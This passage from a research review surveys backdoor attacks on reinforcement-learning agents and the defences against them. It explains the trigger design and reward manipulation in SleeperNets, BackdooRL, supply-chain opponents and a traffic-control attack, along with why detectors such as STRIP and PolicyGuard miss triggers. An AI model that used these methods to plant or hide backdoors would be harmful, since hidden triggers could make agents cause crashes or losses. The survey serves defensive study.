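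The temporal watermark is best described as a harmless backdoor. A buyer has to trust the owner that it is harmless, because the retraining would work just as well on states that nobody had checked for damage. Behzadan and Hsu point out that an attacker could use their own scheme to make a self-driving policy take harmful actions after a particular sequence of states, and that ordinary testing with random inputs might not find the backdoor. They also suggest a benign use, a secret sequence that lets authorised people halt an agent.

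### Copying an agent by watching it

In June 2021, a month after the watermark paper, Chen, Guo and colleagues, again including Zhang, showed in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* that a thief without access to an agent's network can steal the model by watching the agent. The attacker runs the agent in its normal environment and sees the states and actions, but can't alter the states and knows nothing about the network or its training.

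The attack copies an agent through imitation learning, which works much better if the copy and the original use the same family of training algorithm. The attacker therefore has to identify that family first. Chen and colleagues trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms, recorded their actions, and trained a classifier to recognise the algorithm from a run of 200 actions. In Cart-Pole, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing, but only 54% of the time for agents trained with ACER.

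The attacker then trains the copy by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). The copy plays the game while a second network learns to distinguish its play from the original's, and the copy learns to make the two harder to distinguish. The attacker repeats the process until a copy scores as well as the original.

This worked well in Cart-Pole. A copy of an agent trained with PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm, matched the original's score. The two agents' action probabilities were very close in 97% of states, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence) below 0.05. An agent trained with the same algorithm but without imitation behaved quite differently from the original, so the similarity came from the copying and not just from the task.

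An attacker can also use a copy to make adversarial perturbations, because they can examine the copy's network. In Pong, perturbations made on one model worked best against agents from the same algorithm family. Against agents trained with A2C, another actor-critic algorithm, the success rate was 62% when the attacker's model also used A2C and between 9% and 30% when it used a different algorithm. PPO agents were harder to fool, with success rates of 16% for a matching model and 6% to 15% for the others.

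### What the copies left behind

Chen and colleagues then tested whether copying an agent also copies its watermark. They planted Behzadan and Hsu's watermark, a loop of four states, in Cart-Pole agents trained with A2C, PPO and DQN, three for each algorithm, and copied the agents. The copies did as well as the originals in the ordinary game but behaved quite differently on the loop, so they had not learned the watermark. This is probably because the attacker watches only ordinary play, in which the loop's states never occur.

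Behzadan and Hsu designed their watermark to catch people who copy the network itself and explicitly excluded imitation from its scope, so the result shows a limit of their scheme rather than a failure to do what they designed it to do.

The same reasoning should apply to a malicious backdoor whose trigger never appears while the copier is watching, such as the grey square in TrojDRL. Copying a suspect agent from its clean behaviour might therefore produce a copy without the backdoor. But this experiment is weak evidence for that, since it covers only one small game and the easiest case, a trigger that can't occur in normal play. A *Stop-and-Go* trigger is a possible traffic state, so a copier who recorded enough driving might record the harmful response too. Copying the network file also copies the backdoor.

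An attacker could also plan for a model to be copied. *Taught Well Learned Ill*, a 2025 preprint listed on dblp that Zhang co-wrote, is about a backdoor in image classifiers that stays inactive in the original model and becomes active in a model trained to imitate it. So imitation may not always remove a backdoor.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether copies inherit the temporal watermark. Its states come from normal play, so a faithful copy might reproduce it. But the Cart-Pole watermark was only six states long, and a copy that closely matches the original in 97% of states could still differ from it in those six. In the watermark paper, they dismiss distillation, a similar kind of copying, as impractical because it needs so much data and computing power. In the extraction paper, they estimate that imitation takes roughly the same resources as training a new agent, which for Cart-Pole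 takes very few.

### Backdoors outside the policy

Two of the group's other studies are related but do not involve a DRL policy. The first is *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), which dblp lists under Xingshuo Han, Zhang and four others. The attacker poisons the training images of a network that finds lane markings, so that an everyday object such as a traffic cone makes the network draw the lanes in the wrong place. This is a true backdoor, but it is in the car's perception, so even a clean driving policy would follow the wrong lines. In *Stop-and-Go*, the sensor readings are correct and the fault is in the policy.

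The second is *SSD*, the attack on drones' satellite positioning. Wang and colleagues chose manoeuvres as the trigger because they found that false positions do more damage during manoeuvres than when a drone flies straight at a constant speed. With suitable settings, their attack largely evaded three standard detectors. The attacker exploits a weakness that already exists instead of planting one, so the attack is closer to an adversarial perturbation than to a backdoor, although it is called a backdoor.

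## What an attacker needs and what a defender can detect

An attacker needs to influence training to plant a backdoor, and later needs a way to produce the trigger. An attack can require a lot of access at one stage and very little at the other. In *Stop-and-Go*, the attacker has to retrain the controller, but can then trigger the backdoor just by driving the car in front. In TrojDRL, the attacker only has to change states and rewards during training, but must then put a grey square into the agent's view.

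### Three attacks and the access they assume

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack for contests between two agents. The attacker is a dishonest developer who trains the victim's policy from start to finish, and the user hires this developer or downloads the finished policy. In the main tests, the opponent triggered the backdoor by standing still briefly, and the victim began to act like a policy trained to lose quickly.

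They tried this in four contests between simulated robots, including races and sumo wrestling. The victim's win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points when the trigger appeared. The largest drop, from 47.1% to 9.9%, was in a race between two humanoid robots. But the victim also lost that race less often, because 69.3% of the runs with the trigger ended in ties.

The attacker in *SleeperNets* controls the victim's training process, for instance through a hacked server, and must be able to add a trigger pattern to the agent's observations after deployment. After each training episode, the attacker adds this trigger to some of the recorded states and changes the corresponding rewards but not the actions.

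The paper proves that fixed rewards, like the +1 and −1 in TrojDRL, can fail no matter how large they are. In one example, whenever the discount factor is above 0.5, another action leads to enough later reward to outweigh the bonus for the target action. In a second example, the bonus spoils the agent's normal behaviour by making a slow route more rewarding than a fast one.

SleeperNets avoids the first problem by cancelling the value of whatever comes next. If V(s′) is the value of the next state, the reward in a triggered state is

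r = 1 − γV(s′) for the target action, and r = −γV(s′) for any other action.

The return adds the future value γV(s′) back, so it is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, whatever happens afterwards. A correction to the previous step's reward keeps the bonus from distorting normal behaviour. With these rewards, the best policy always takes the target action when the trigger is present and otherwise acts like the best clean policy.

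The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs in normal operation, so it does not cover the triggers in *Stop-and-Go*, which are possible traffic states. The attack can still work in practice if such states are rare enough. In six simulated tasks, including motorway merging, car racing and bitcoin trading, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time, and the backdoored agents kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return. A version of TrojDRL that could not alter actions succeeded between 57.2% and 99.8% of the time. However, the altered rewards in SleeperNets can become very large, so a victim who checks for outliers might notice them.

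*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) drops most of these assumptions. The attacker supplies a ready-made opponent for other people to train their agents against. The attacker cannot read or change the victim agent's parameters, observations or rewards, and the opponent makes only legal moves. The trigger is a four-step pause, during which the opponent does nothing, and it occurs only now and then. If the victim responds with the actions the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The victim then earns more reward, so its own training reinforces the response.

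Liu and colleagues tested this supply-chain attack on three two-player video games. When the trigger had a 3% chance of starting during training, the attack's success rate ranged from 31% for one Pong agent to 91% for one Boxing agent. The "over 90%" in their abstract is the best case. In every comparison, agents with an LSTM memory were more vulnerable than those without one. The Boxing agent's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30% of its time on the trigger, but only to 75.1 when it spent 5%.

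The attack was not always well hidden. One attacked Pong agent averaged 15.3 points without the trigger, compared with 18.9 for a clean agent. The malicious opponent also has to track its reward and switch between modes, and a careful user might notice this in the opponent's code.

| Attack | Control during training | Trigger in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdooRL | All of the training | Opponent stands still | Win rate falls by 17 to 37 points |
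| SleeperNets | Recorded states and rewards | Pattern added to observations | 100% success in six tasks |
| Supply-chain attack | One opponent's moves | Opponent does nothing for four steps | 31% to 91% success in three games |

On the same Boxing task, Liu and colleagues measured success rates of 99.1% for TrojDRL, 93.6% for BackdooRL and 91.3% for their own attack, so the attacker lost little on that task by giving up access. This matters for traffic control because a manufacturer that trains its own controller may still buy simulated drivers for the training. In principle, a malicious simulated driver could reward the controller by driving more smoothly after the controller responds as the attacker wants. Liu and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate the danger, but their main experiments all use games.

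The victim's choice of training methods also affects the risk. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,664 cases and found that six of seven common methods for keeping an agent able to learn weakened backdoors. The seventh, sharpness-aware minimisation, strengthened them, and combinations of the methods also tended to strengthen them.

### Why defences for image classifiers transfer poorly

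Zhang's group has worked on two defences for image classifiers that show what would have to change to defend an agent. In *DeepSweep* (2020), Qiu, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues try to disrupt the trigger by altering the image. They tested 71 image transformations to find which disrupt backdoors best. The defender applies one set while retraining the suspect model and another to every image the model receives in use. The chosen transformations worked against eight kinds of backdoor attack.

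This works because a slightly distorted stop sign is still a stop sign, but may no longer trigger the backdoor. In a traffic state, however, changing a gap from 2.4 metres to 4 metres also changes the correct acceleration. Alterations small enough to leave the correct action the same might not move the state out of the trigger region, which the attacker has made wide enough for a human driver to reach.

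Retraining an agent is also harder than retraining an image classifier, since it takes new experience in the environment instead of a set of labelled pictures. Retraining without the trigger did little against two of the attacks above. Wang, Javed and colleagues retrained their victims on 1,000 normal episodes. In sumo, the win rate against the trigger rose from 10.9% to 22.5%, still below the 28.1% without the trigger, and in the humanoid race it fell further. They suspect that the agent keeps its losing behaviour because normal play rarely contains the trigger. In the supply-chain attack, 128,000 extra training steps against normal opponents reduced one agent's trigger success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

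Jin and colleagues look for signs that a network is processing an input abnormally. They check how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model, and how the network's internal activity and features compare with those for clean examples. With a classifier, each picture has one correct class, so the defender can compare it with clean examples from that class. An agent may have several good actions in a state, and the states it meets change with its behaviour, so a defender would have to compare each state with similar situations. For a sequential trigger, the defender would also need to check several steps together, since each step might look normal on its own.

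Some image defences work on agents when the trigger is a patch of pixels. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) tested STRIP, which blends an input with other images and checks whether the model's output stays unusually constant. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. STRIP averaged 0.900 on three Atari games, higher than Guo and Huang's own defence.

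STRIP's score fell to 0.482 when Guo and Huang replaced the learned backdoor with a separate bad policy and a simple rule that switches to it when the trigger appears. STRIP's blending probably spoils the exact pattern that the rule detects. Wang, Javed and colleagues had rejected this kind of rule because a user could find it in the code, but that protects only users who can inspect the program. There is also no obvious way to apply STRIP to an opponent's movements, and Guo and Huang did not test it in the two-player contests.

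### Watching how the agent acts

BehaviorGuard, the defence by Yu and colleagues, looks for unusual action probabilities and needs no knowledge of the trigger. The defender first records the average probability μ of each action and its standard deviation σ in clean runs. The drift score at each step is then

D = ½ Σ ((p − μ)/σ)², summed over all actions.

Suppose an agent has two actions, each with an average probability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a score of 1, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 16. BehaviorGuard combines the average score over a run with the share of steps that have rare scores, and flags the run if the total exceeds that of 95% of clean runs. About one clean run in twenty should therefore cause a false alarm.

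On four Atari games with patch triggers, the AUROC was above 0.90. The contests from BackdooRL were harder because an agent's behaviour varies with its opponent's, even without a trigger. The basic method scored only 0.80 to 0.84 on these contests, but adding a measure of how abruptly the drift changes raised this to between 0.96 and 0.98. Yu and colleagues also tested a patch that moves around the four corners of the screen in four steps. BehaviorGuard recovered 98% of the performance lost to this sequential trigger, compared with 87.5% for SHINE, an earlier defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent.

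BehaviorGuard recovers performance by replacing suspicious actions. After five suspicious steps in a row, it substitutes a reference action half the time. In Breakout, this raised the agent's average score with the trigger from 33 to 518. That is higher than its score of 445 without the trigger, so the substitutions must have done more than undo the backdoor.

The reference action is the one the agent most often took at the same point in earlier clean runs, regardless of the current state. This could be dangerous on a road, because the usual acceleration 155 seconds into a drive does not account for the car in front now. Waiting five steps may also be too slow. A controller that acts ten times a second would lose half a second, and the crash in *Stop-and-Go* took only about one second.

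The defender needs the agent's action probabilities and trustworthy records of clean behaviour. Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor shifts the agent's behaviour even when the trigger is absent, so someone who has only the suspect agent may struggle to get such records. BehaviorGuard was less stable against untargeted attacks, and it may need recalibrating when opponents or policies change. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested it against attackers who deliberately keep the drift in behaviour small.

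PolicyGuard needs less access, only the agent's states and actions and a clean environment to run it in. Guo and Huang record 20,000 normal episodes and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The uncertainty is low for behaviour close to what the model has seen and high for unfamiliar behaviour. In a simplified case with one reference point at distance d, the uncertainty is

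U = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. It is 0.22 at half of ℓ and 0.98 at twice ℓ. The real model uses many reference points and takes in whole episodes, so PolicyGuard fills in the steps that haven't happened yet with endings from recorded episodes. It can then judge each step as it happens.

PolicyGuard's average AUROC was 0.856 for patch triggers, 0.859 for triggers made of an opponent's moves, and above 0.86 for the rule-based backdoors that defeated STRIP. Guo and Huang also prove that triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty, but the proof assumes that triggered steps lie further from the reference points than normal steps do. The attacker in *Stop-and-Go* picks trigger states close to ordinary traffic to avoid such a gap. PolicyGuard might still detect the unusual acceleration, since it uses the action as well as the state.

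False alarms are a bigger problem than the AUROC suggests. Against Q-Inception, a newer attack, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered steps in Pong but flagged 10.1% of normal ones. If one step in a thousand were triggered, there would be about 134 false alarms for every correct one. PolicyGuard only detects backdoors, so the user still has to decide what the agent should do after an alarm. Its accuracy also dropped sharply when Guo and Huang added random noise above a certain level to the states.

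### Searching for the trigger

*Plan2Cleanse* describes a defence that looks for the trigger, ideally before anyone uses the agent. The defender runs the agent in a simulator and searches for opponent moves that make it perform badly. The search explores a tree of possible moves, spending more time on branches where the agent's reward has already fallen. The defender needs a simulator and the ability to query the agent, but not the agent's parameters or clean data.

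The table shows how often a search of up to 1,000 episodes found a trigger. PolicyCleanse is an earlier defence that trains a second agent to look for triggers. In the wireless network, a simulated phone sends signal measurements to a backdoored controller, and the three rows differ in how readily the backdoor responds to its trigger.

| Task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
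| Humanoid race | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Four-legged robot race | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Wireless network, high response | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Wireless network, moderate response | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Wireless network, minimal response | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

Random search did nearly as well as PolicyCleanse in the four-legged race, so those triggers were fairly easy to find by chance. The search found no triggers in clean agents. But it can miss rare triggers, so a failed search doesn't prove that an agent is clean. If the reward doesn't capture bad behaviour, the defender also has to define it.

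Once the search has found a trigger, Plan2Cleanse can check for similar moves and use the simulator to choose a safer action. In the humanoid race, this raised the victim's win rate against the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%. In the four-legged race, the win rate reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse. For patch triggers in Pong, where the best possible score was 1, Plan2Cleanse raised the average score from 0.03 to 0.95, but the average was only 0.75 with a larger patch.

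### Instant triggers, sequential triggers and sensor values

All three defences handled both instant and sequential triggers, but their results are not directly comparable. The figures for BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard measure how well those defences separate triggered from normal behaviour, while the figures for Plan2Cleanse measure how often a search succeeds.

| | BehaviorGuard | PolicyGuard | Plan2Cleanse |
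|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Unusual action probabilities | Unfamiliar states and actions | Inputs that make the agent fail |
| Instant triggers (patches) | AUROC above 0.90 | Average AUROC 0.856 | Pong score restored from 0.03 to 0.95 |
| Sequential triggers (opponent's moves) | AUROC 0.96 to 0.98 | Average AUROC 0.859 | Found in 94.6% to 99.7% of searches |

BehaviorGuard has the highest detection scores for sequential triggers, but it requires the most access to the agent because it reads the action probabilities. PolicyGuard suits a user who can only watch the agent. Of the three, only Plan2Cleanse can show the user what the trigger is.

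The three papers report no tests on traffic control or real sensors. The robot contests use physical quantities as states, but only in simulation, and the triggers are an opponent's movements. The wireless network in *Plan2Cleanse* comes closest to traffic control, because the attacker hides the trigger in a sequence of measurements that the controller reads. Yu and colleagues class the trigger in *Stop-and-Go* as instant because it is a single state, but they did not test their defence on it. Their basic formula wouldn't apply directly, because it requires a probability for each action and the traffic controller returns a single acceleration.

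Plan2Cleanse looks like the best fit for that controller, because a traffic simulator already exists and the defender would only have to search over ways of driving the car in front. The hard part would be telling a crash caused by a backdoor from an unavoidable one. For each crash, the defender could check whether braking would have prevented it, as it did for the clean controllers in *Stop-and-Go*.
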